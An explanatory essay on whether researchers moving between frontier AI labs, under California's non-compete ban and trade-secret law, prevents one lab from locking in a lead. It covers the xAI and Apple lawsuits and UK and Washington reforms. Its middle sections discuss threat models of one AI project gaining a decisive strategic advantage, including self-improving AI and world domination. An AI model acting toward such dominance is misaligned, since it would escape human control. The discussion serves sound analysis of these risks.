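# Can researchers changing jobs keep one AI lab from locking in a lead? Non-compete bans, bidding wars and consolidation

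## What is the claim that job moves limit AI consolidation?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable available. These companies are usually called frontier labs, and researchers often move between them. Many of these moves happen in California, where the law voids almost every non-compete, a contract term that bars workers from joining or starting a rival for some period after they leave. This freedom may limit how far the industry can consolidate. A lab may merge with a competitor or hire a start-up's whole team, but the people it gains can resign and take what they know to their next employer.

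The claim is that job moves prevent lock-in, where a lab keeps its lead because rivals cannot get the people or knowledge they need to catch up. A lead can be measured in capability or in the time a rival needs to reach the same level. The claim has five steps, and each can be tested in a different way.

| | Step | Question that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A frontier lab's lead rests partly on know-how. | How long do leads last, and how much do job moves shorten them? |
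| 2 | Much of that know-how lives in people. | How much of a lab's know-how can a person or team carry away? |
| 3 | Those people may leave. | Which labs can forbid a researcher to join a rival? What else can a lab do to stop knowledge leaving? |
| 4 | Rivals hire them. | What did the bidding wars of 2025 and 2026 buy? Do the moves scatter talent or gather it in a few labs? |
| 5 | So buying a lab does not secure its advantage. | When a lab is bought or merged, do its researchers stay? |

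Evidence from other industries is relevant to every step of this argument, as is the possibility that AI systems will take over most of the research.

Step 5 could be false even if steps 1 to 4 are true. For step 5 to hold, know-how has to leave the lab faster than the lab produces more of it, and it has to reach somewhere with the computers to use it. Most of the disagreement is about these two conditions.

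The five-step version is a reconstruction from writers who mostly had other purposes, and none of them sets out the whole chain. The closest is a newsletter by Vanham and Gordon (2023), *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California*, written for Fortune in the week when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Employees had threatened to quit together and follow Altman. Vanham and Gordon argued that California law gave the threat its force, drawing on Sampsa Samila, a professor at the business school IESE who has studied the law's effect on the state's technology sector. They noted that a non-compete in China can bar an employee from working for a competitor for up to two years, and they thought such clauses made business more orderly and competition more static.

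The episode only partly supports the claim, though, because the company best placed to take the staff was Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. If everyone had gone there, the freedom to leave would have let one of the world's largest firms absorb a frontier lab without buying it.

### What a departing researcher can take

Training a frontier model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the processing power a lab uses to train models, run them and do experiments. Data is the text, images, code and recorded tasks a model learns from. "Algorithms" covers the network's design and the method for training it. Skilled people choose which ideas to try, run the experiments and fix what breaks.

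A researcher who resigns leaves behind the company's compute, data, code and trained model parameters, but remembers which kinds of data proved useful. Ideas about algorithms move easily between labs. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) identified the movement of staff and interns as an important way that AI ideas spread. He also pointed out that knowledge about algorithms is a non-rival good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, so the old lab still has an idea after a researcher takes it to a new one.

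The researcher's working time, by contrast, is gained by the new employer and lost by the old one, so the direction of a move matters a great deal. When a leader's employee joins a follower, the follower gains both knowledge and labour. When the leader hires from a follower, it gains the follower's ideas, the follower loses the person who had them, and the gap can widen. Step 4, that rivals hire the people who leave, is compatible with either pattern.

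Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down or cannot fully do so. Suppose a training run has been going for three weeks on thousands of chips when the model's error suddenly jumps. Anyone at the lab can read the run's settings in a file, but the file does not cover whether to wait for the error to come back down or to return to the previous day's saved copy and skip the batch of data that seems to have caused the jump. An engineer who has seen many such jumps makes that judgment quickly. A rival could work it out independently, after ruining some runs, or hire the engineer.

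The news site Axios similarly reported, in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, that the researchers labs most want can tell which ideas are worth trying, have already run very large experiments, and can persuade other scientists to join them. Their ability to recruit makes departures cluster, since hiring one researcher can help a lab attract others, while the lab that person left can lose more staff.

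One reason to doubt how much of a lead this kind of knowledge explains is that compute may matter more. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs run short of computing power for experiments well before they run short of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. If that rough guess is anywhere near right, a rival that hires the leader's best people but has a tenth of the leader's chips will test their ideas much more slowly.

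The other reason is that AI may make tacit knowledge explicit. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models an economy in which powerful AI turns knowledge that was inseparable from particular people into a written form that others can own and control. A lab whose AI systems had absorbed its engineers' judgment would lose less when an engineer left. This would weaken step 2 even if the law and hiring stayed the same.

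### The routes to consolidation

A merger combines two companies into one, which holds the chips, data, code and model parameters of both. In an acqui-hire, one company buys another mainly to hire its staff. In a license-and-hire deal, a larger company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up.

Press reports tend to use "acqui-hire" loosely for both of the last two. Axios applies it to Nvidia's hiring of the team behind Essential AI and to Google's deal, worth more than $2 billion, to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at the chatbot company Character.ai. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. This is an example of step 5, since Shazeer went to a competitor even after Google had paid for the hire, but it is only one example,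 and Google had the use of Shazeer's work in the meantime.

The remaining route is a merge-and-assist clause, in which a lab promises to stop competing with, and start helping, another project that is close to building advanced AI. The best-known example is in the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's stated concern is that the late stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

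The clause does not specify who judges whether the other project is value-aligned or who estimates its chance of success. It also does not mention a purchase, a transfer of staff or a pooling of compute. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause more mildly, as one about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Charter commitment to stop competing and step aside still stands. In *Our principles*, a new set of principles for the company published in April 2026, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he does not promise that it will stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment, though Altman does not say that OpenAI has withdrawn the Charter.

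The clause matters because it treats consolidation as a safety measure. Two labs that join forces near the finish have more room to be careful than two that are racing, provided no third lab is close behind. Job moves make that condition harder to meet, because a lab that promises to redirect its own efforts can't guarantee that its researchers will go along. Those who dislike the arrangement can take what they know to a third lab.

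Bostrom saw the same difficulty in open publication. He argued that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could tighten the competition around the arrival of advanced AI, making it more likely that a lab could win only by forgoing any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. In later slides, Bostrom (2017) stated the underlying observation that openness reduces the gap between the leading developer and the rest. Someone who fears a reckless race more than a dominant lab could accept all five steps and still regret them.

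### Why a lasting lead matters

The standard term for the dominance people fear one AI lab could gain is "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an online reading group on the book run by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), a participant gave the definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A company could lead the AI industry for decades without coming near that level.

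A commercial lead turns into something of that kind mostly through speed. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. He made an exception for abrupt change. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A less extreme version of the worry concerns income. *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that commanding technological leads, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, have always eroded through imitation and diffusion. It asks whether a lead in AI could compound instead, so that rivals might match the leader's models and still not match its economic gains.

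Whether a lead erodes or compounds depends on whether insights leak between projects. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could pull far ahead of everything else. In a summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he calls the increase in capability "fast" and "local", where "fast" means weeks or hours.

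Hanson asked what makes the best competitor in a field much better than the second best. The factors he listed include unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Information leaks narrow the gap, because the more competitors learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great transitions mainly because information had become much leakier, and he expected leaks and shared standards to limit inequality among AI developers too.

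Yudkowsky accepted the list of factors but denied that the leaks would amount to much. He argued that AI projects of the time used such different designs that hardly anything one system learned was usable in another. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system built on other principles, so improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would stay where they arose. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then converge, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough to build on one another's work. In *How Different AGI Software*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he added that one team could pull far ahead only if small groups that share little produced innovations far broader and larger than is normal in software.

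Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly discussing what AI systems could pass to one another, so applying their arguments to employees extends them. Hanson's view of designs has held up better so far. The leading labs now build on variants of the transformer, and an engineer who has trained one lab's models can be useful at another within weeks. But this helps other labs catch up only while people make the improvements. If an AI system makes them inside one company's data centre, Yudkowsky's view that gains stay where they are made becomes more plausible again.

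The most direct argument against the claim, Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), assumes steady progress across many projects, at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, rather than a sudden leap. It still gives at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage. In the model behind this estimate, each project innovates at its own rate and either publishes its innovations or hoards them. Everyone can use published innovations, but only the owner can use hoarded ones. The project with the biggest hoard is therefore ahead, even if the rest of the world combined innovates much faster, and its lead over the runner-up grows.

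Kokotajlo discusses leaks without giving them a number. Adding one shows what job moves can do. Suppose both labs hoard everything, and each secret becomes public after a certain average time. The gap between them then settles at

gap = (leader's rate − runner-up's rate) × average life of a secret.

If the leading lab makes 12 innovations a year, the runner-up makes 10, and secrets last a year, the gap settles at two innovations. If job moves cut the life of a secret to six months, the gap shrinks to one. Leaks therefore limit the lead but don't remove it. If both labs work ten times faster while secrets still last a year, the gap grows to 20 innovations. The runner-up is no further behind in time, because it is also moving faster, but it is ten times further behind in capability.

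Kokotajlo's central point is that leaks will become only a little more frequent while research accelerates enormously, because he expects people to keep working in companies and governments much like today's. A three-year lead would then be worth 30 to 300 years at the Industrial Revolution's pace. One of his historical examples supports this view. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Another example counts against it. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project does. A frontier lab in California probably falls somewhere between the two. It can guard its files much better than England could guard its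 mills, but its researchers, unlike the physicists of a wartime weapons programme, can quit and join a competitor.

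## Which labs can forbid a researcher to join a rival?

Whether a lab can stop a researcher from moving straight to a rival depends mostly on where the researcher works. In California, labs can't do this by contract. In London, Google DeepMind reportedly keeps some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, lets employers enforce non-competes against well-paid staff until a ban takes effect on 30 June 2027.

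### California

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract term that stops a person from pursuing a lawful occupation or running a lawful business, with exceptions for owners who sell or break up a business. Judges in England and America had long accepted restraints on a person's trade if the terms were reasonable, and California's courts did the same until 1872, when the state's new Civil Code dropped the test of reasonableness. The Legislature moved the rule to the Business and Professions Code in 1941.

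The leading case on the scope of California's ban on non-competes is the state Supreme Court's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards joined the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a tax manager in 1997. His contract barred him from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served for 18 months after leaving, and from seeking work from any client of his office for a year. He could still work as an accountant for anyone else. In 2002, after the US government indicted Andersen in the Enron investigation, the firm sold part of its tax practice to the bank HSBC. HSBC offered Edwards a job on condition that he give up all claims against Andersen in exchange for release from the non-compete. Edwards refused, Andersen fired him, HSBC withdrew its offer, and he sued.

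Andersen argued that the law forbids only contracts that shut a person out of a profession altogether. The trial court agreed that such a narrow clause was valid, and some federal judges had read the statute the same way. The California Supreme Court rejected this "narrow-restraint exception" and said that anyone who wanted one should ask the Legislature. This rules out the clause an AI lab would probably most want, such as a six-month ban on training large models at two named competitors.

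An employer can also discourage a move by making it expensive. In 1965 the same court refused to enforce a pension plan that cut off a retired employee's payments because he had gone to work for a competitor. But in 1999 federal judges upheld an IBM agreement under which an employee forfeited stock options by joining a competitor within six months. *Edwards* later rejected the reasoning behind the IBM decision, which matters to labs that pay their researchers largely in shares. For contracts signed since 1 January 2026, section 16608 also forbids terms that make workers pay their employer a debt or penalty because they leave, with certain exceptions (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*).

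Even a void non-compete can deter an employee from leaving, since they might not know it is void or be able to afford to find out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023) quotes state Attorney General Rob Bonta as estimating that about 45% of California businesses still put non-competes in their contracts. Bonta added that an employer did not necessarily break the law by including a term that no court would enforce.

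California's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), one of two laws on non-competes that took effect on 1 January 2024, makes any non-compete that is void under California law unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". A former employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, even if the employee signed it and did all the work outside California. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for damages, a court order or both, and the employer pays their legal fees if they win.

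The companion law, Assembly Bill 1076, wrote *Edwards* into the statute. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies. It also covers contracts that the restrained person is not a party to, so it can reach an agreement between two companies not to hire each other's staff. The bill made it unlawful to put a void non-compete in a contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to notify affected staff individually in writing that the clause was void, including people who had left since the start of 2022.

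### What remains uncertain in California

The court in *Edwards* left two questions open because Edwards had not contested them: whether an employer can enforce a non-compete that it needs to protect its trade secrets, and whether it can stop a departing employee from recruiting former colleagues. Edwards's contract forbade such recruiting for 18 months. A term like this could slow the clustered departures typical of AI. Quinn Emanuel's *Key Employee Mobility Issue Survives California Supreme Court Review* (2025), a law-firm memorandum, interprets the law since 2024 as voiding virtually any non-solicitation agreement in employment, so a lab that relied on one would be taking a risk.

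The larger uncertainty concerns forum-selection clauses, which specify the court that must hear any dispute. An employer outside California will usually choose its home courts, and those courts will usually apply their own law. Section 925 of California's Labor Code partly guards against this by letting people who mainly live and work in California strike out a term that sends their disputes to another state or strips them of California's protection. But Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes an exception that removes this safeguard from employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. A star researcher negotiating a package worth millions is much more likely than most employees to have used a lawyer.

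Section 925 also leaves out people who signed elsewhere and have only just moved to California, and people hired by a California employer who have not yet moved. Senate Bill 699 aimed to protect both groups, but it is less clear whether the law can override a forum clause. In July 2025, in a shareholder dispute, *EpicentRx*, the California Supreme Court confirmed that judges may refuse to enforce such a clause if enforcing it would violate a fundamental policy of the state. The court put the burden of proving this on the person resisting the clause. Quinn Emanuel points out that the Labor Code expressly forbids workers to sign away their rights, while the Business and Professions Code, which contains section 16600, does not. In September 2025 the court asked for new arguments on the burden of proof in another case, *Lathrop v. Thor Motor Coach*.

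In practice, the old employer asks a court in its own state to enforce the non-compete while the researcher, often with the new employer's help, asks a California court to void it. Both cases can go ahead until one reaches a final judgment. A frontier lab can afford the legal fees for a researcher it badly wants, but a ten-person start-up may decide to hire somebody else.

### The rest of the United States

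In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, issued a rule banning most non-competes across the country, which would have removed most of these differences between states. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August. On 5 September 2025, after a change of administration, the FTC announced that it would drop its appeal and accept the rule's end. It now brings cases against individual employers, which helps a researcher only if the agency acts against that researcher's employer. Quinn Emanuel thinks action by Congress is very unlikely, so the states will probably go on deciding whether employers can enforce non-competes.

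Washington is the most important state for AI after California. In 2023 Vanham and Gordon found only three other states with bans as strict as California's, none of them a technology hub. WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, now counts Washington as the seventh state with a comprehensive ban. The governor signed the law on 23 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026). The law covers employees and independent contractors who work in the state.

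Until the ban starts, Washington's existing law bars non-competes only for employees who earn less than $126,858.83 in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Frontier researchers earn far more, so employers can still bind the people whose movement matters most for this question.

The ban will also void clauses that people signed years ago. Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026) adds that it covers some agreements not to approach customers, and terms that make a worker forfeit or repay money for taking up lawful business. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noncompete Saga Continues*, the old law still governs suits that employers file before 30 June 2027. An employer that wants to enforce a noncompete against someone who leaves this winter therefore has a reason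 to sue before then.

No such ban is expected in Texas. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) illustrates the conflict between states with an executive who signs a non-compete in Texas, where it is valid, and then moves to a job in California. Senate Bill 699 requires California judges to treat the clause as unenforceable, but it can't stop a Texas judge from enforcing it.

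Florida's CHOICE Act, which the legislature passed in April 2025, favours employers much more. It permits non-competes or garden leave of up to four years. During garden leave, a departing worker is still paid but may not work for anyone else. With narrow exceptions, the act also requires judges to issue an early order barring a covered employee from working for any business that offers services similar to those the old employer has offered in the past three years. No frontier lab is headquartered in Florida, so the act has little direct effect on the AI race now, but it shows how far a state can go to attract employers who worry about leaks.

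### London and China

English courts enforce non-competes more readily than California's but less readily than Florida's. They uphold a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government Working Paper Options to Reform Noncompete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2025) explains. About five million UK workers have a non-compete.

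Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is the frontier lab best known for using non-competes. It reportedly bars some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, during which they draw their normal salaries and do no active work (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). This resembles garden leave, but legally someone on garden leave is still an employee, usually serving out a notice period, while a non-compete applies after the job has ended. English law lets an employer use both, one after the other.

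Paying researchers' salaries while they wait removes some of the hardship for them, but the rival still has to wait too. A lab that spends billions of dollars on chips can easily afford a year's pay for one departing researcher, even a very well-paid one.

British governments have promised for years to limit non-competes. Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) traces the idea to 2016. In May 2023 the Conservative government chose a three-month cap over a full ban, but it had not acted by the July 2024 election. The present Labour government reopened the question with a working paper in November 2025. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* lists the paper's options, which include a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below the threshold combined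 with a three-month cap above it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) backed reform in its response.

AI start-ups then pushed for more. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, in Ukrainian). On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. He said some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). But *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), a barristers' note published the same day, observed that nobody yet knew what the legislation would contain. Finance and consulting groups asked for reform short of abolition (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham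 against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later in October gave employers little further clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

The effect on frontier researchers will depend on the details. A three-month cap would cut a twelve-month wait by three quarters. A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would not help those who earn several times that amount. Even a complete ban might achieve little if firms respond with longer garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) expects in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*. A lab could get much the same delay by requiring twelve months' notice and telling leavers to spend it at home. The government seems aware of this, since its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said it will look at long notice periods too.

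Chinese non-competes can last up to two years, at least twice as long as DeepMind's. Vanham and Gordon thought the rules in France, where the AI company Mistral is based, were similar. Staff at Mistral or a Chinese lab would have less leverage if they threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did, because a rival could not put them to work straight away.

### One resignation in three cities

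Suppose a researcher who earns $1 million a year resigns on 4 January 2027, with no notice period to serve, and wants to join a rival in the same city. The researcher's contract contains a twelve-month non-compete.

| City | Earliest start at the rival | What could change the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 5 January 2027 | Nothing in the non-compete, which is void |
| London | 4 January 2028 | A court might find twelve months too long; a six-month clause would end in July 2027 |
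| Seattle | 30 June 2027 | If the employer sues before that date and wins under the old law, 4 January 2028 |

If the San Francisco lab threatens in writing to enforce the non-compete, its former researcher can sue. In London, the researcher could have to wait more than a year to join a rival, because a notice period would be added to the non-compete. If the Seattle researcher resigned six months later, in July 2027, the lab there would be unable to enforce a non-compete, as in San Francisco.

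The dates are harder to predict if the researcher moves to California for the new job. As written, Senate Bill 699 frees someone from a non-compete signed in Seattle or London on arrival, because it isn't limited to clauses signed in other American states. The old employer could still ask its local court for an order, and an English judge doesn't have to follow California law.

Waits of this length can cancel the effect of job moves on a lead. In the earlier example of two labs, job moves halved the gap by cutting the life of a secret from a year to six months. If every leaver must wait six months before starting work, secrets last a year again and the gap returns to its full size. This simplified calculation assumes that all knowledge loses value at the same rate. An engineer's sense of when to abandon a failing training run probably stays useful longer than a particular result does. A rival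 that must wait a year for a new hire still learns something, but the knowledge that loses value fastest arrives too late to help.

Different waiting times also make hiring between labs uneven. A London lab can hire from San Francisco at once, while a San Francisco lab hiring from London may have to wait or go to court. If the leading lab were in London, Beijing or (until next summer) Seattle, job moves would erode its lead more slowly than if it were in California.

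### How much of the workforce the California rule covers

No exact figure is available. In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the closest thing to a census, an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. The reported results divide them by employer and by broad region of the world but give no figure for California or any other state, and Zeki may have missed people with little public information about them.

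A lab's headquarters is a rough guide to whether California's ban on non-competes covers its researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in the state. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% joined one of three Californian companies (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). That figure overstates the ban's coverage, because the law depends on where a person works, and these companies have offices abroad. Anthropic was one of the two companies that gained most as DeepMind's share of hiring shrank in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic but stays in London has a contract under English law, even though Anthropic is Californian.

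Even so, the share of researchers covered is probably rising. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff are growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, compared with 27% at DeepMind. A reasonable guess is that section 16600 protects most researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a smaller share at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. It offers almost no protection to people working for Chinese labs in China.

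## What else can a lab do to stop knowledge leaving?

A California lab can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but it can forbid them to take its secrets and sue if they do. It can also limit how much any one employee knows, though all these methods protect files much better than ideas.

### What trade-secret law protects

A trade secret is valuable information that is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI lab, this could include source code, trained model parameters, unpublished training methods and records of failed experiments. The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets the owner sue anyone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses a secret. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), a court can order the defendant to stop, award damages or a reasonable royalty,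 and add a further sum if the theft was wilful and malicious. The Act does not stop a rival from working out the same method independently.

Employees who change labs may use their general skill and experience, such as knowing how to train large models. They may not disclose their old employer's specific secrets, even from memory. Reciting unpublished training settings is as much a disclosure as emailing the file. In practice, the law mostly catches people who copy things, because disclosure from memory is harder to prove. A download usually leaves a log, unlike a remark at a whiteboard, and even the engineer may struggle to separate a secret setting from an experienced person's sense of roughly where the setting should be.

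A judge can also act before any harm is done, if someone threatens to misuse a secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let the judge keep the person out of the new job, which is the order an employer would most like. The judge may put conditions on the job, but only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what the person knows. The order also can't conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, such as California's section 16600.

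Many other states give employers a stronger argument. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a lab may have grounds to sue just because a former researcher's new job is likely to draw on knowledge from the old one. For example, even an honest researcher who planned one lab's next model would find it hard to do the same job at a competitor without using that knowledge.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) traces the rule to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a state appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another appeal court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. An employer suing a rival in California therefore has to show that the rival itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

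### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, tested these rules in two cases. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of company shares, quit three days later, and then admitted in writing to taking secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing.

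Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued an *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on 2 September. Li had to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, list every place where he had stored xAI's information, and answer questions under oath. The order also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discussing it with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

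So a lab in California did keep an engineer from working for its rivals for a time, and xAI had to confirm that the condition for his release was met. But the order rested on evidence about files, and it was due to expire on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it. It also did little to test the federal limits on such orders. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order, and was more worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

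In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and xAI accused OpenAI of orchestrating the departures to get xAI's secrets. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) shows that the evidence against the eight varied widely. Li had reportedly uploaded the company's entire code base to a personal cloud account. xAI accused another engineer of copying files, including a recording of a meeting where Musk discussed future plans. Two people admitted to keeping work chats on their own devices and sharing information from them with a third party. One had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not allege that two of the others had taken anything.

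Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because the complaint described the employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. Two of them had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal around the time they took files. Lin did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built anything from them or made the jobs depend on them.

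One engineer had allegedly taken source code about a month before starting at OpenAI, probably in a similar role. Lin would not infer that he had used the code there. As Nathan and colleagues report, she reasoned that allowing this inference would expose an employer to a lawsuit whenever a new hire had taken files without the employer's knowledge.

xAI's early success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. Because the restraining order had kept Li from ever starting work at OpenAI, Tishler points out, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used what he took.

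Lin gave xAI three weeks to rewrite its complaint and refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate. The new version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported xAI's argument that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had used such techniques in Grok 4.

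On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that asking job candidates about their past work is routine, and that xAI had treated it as encouragement to steal. If courts did the same, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

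The ruling matters because interviews themselves spread knowledge. A lab that interviews 50 researchers from its rivals and hires five has heard all 50 describe their work. Candidates are still not allowed to reveal secrets, but they can explain the kinds of problems they worked on and which of their published ideas they think are most promising. Lin's decision does not bind other judges, though it is consistent with the earlier California cases.

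Even if a case like xAI's went further, it would be hard to prove. A company that steals a customer list reveals the theft when it calls the customers, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a competitor trained its model with a stolen method. Tishler suggests looking for signs such as an unexpected jump in capability or suspiciously similar features. These signs are weak at frontier labs because rival models share a basic design and all improve quickly.

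### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit, filed on 10 July 2026, includes the kind of allegation that xAI's lacked. It concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but the legal questions are the same. Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's acquired device company io Products, and two former Apple employees. One, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The other, Chang Liu, is an engineer who spent eight years at Apple before joining OpenAI in January 2026.

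Apple claims that Liu kept a company laptop and found a flaw that still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly joked about this to a former colleague and then downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. Tan allegedly used Apple's internal project names when interviewing its staff. Apple also says that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts", including batteries and circuit boards, to "show and tell" sessions, and encouraged people still at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews.

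OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. If Apple can prove them, it will have shown conduct very different from asking candidates about their past work. In March, Tishler listed explicit instructions from recruiters to bring confidential material among the things that could have saved xAI's complaint.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, made the same distinction in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. More than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI when Apple sued.

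In August, Apple asked the court to stop OpenAI from using Apple's information before trial. Judge Edward Davila indicated at a hearing on 14 October that he was "highly likely" to grant the order, according to Mendes (2026) in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. OpenAI then voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets. Two days later, Davila approved a formal agreement that lets Apple's expert inspect copies of any OpenAI employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information.

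Apple has since described this as an order to OpenAI to "stop using" its confidential information. That wording could suggest that a judge had found OpenAI was using it, but no court has ruled on whether anyone took a trade secret, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The terms it describes restrict what OpenAI may do with information, but not whom it may employ.

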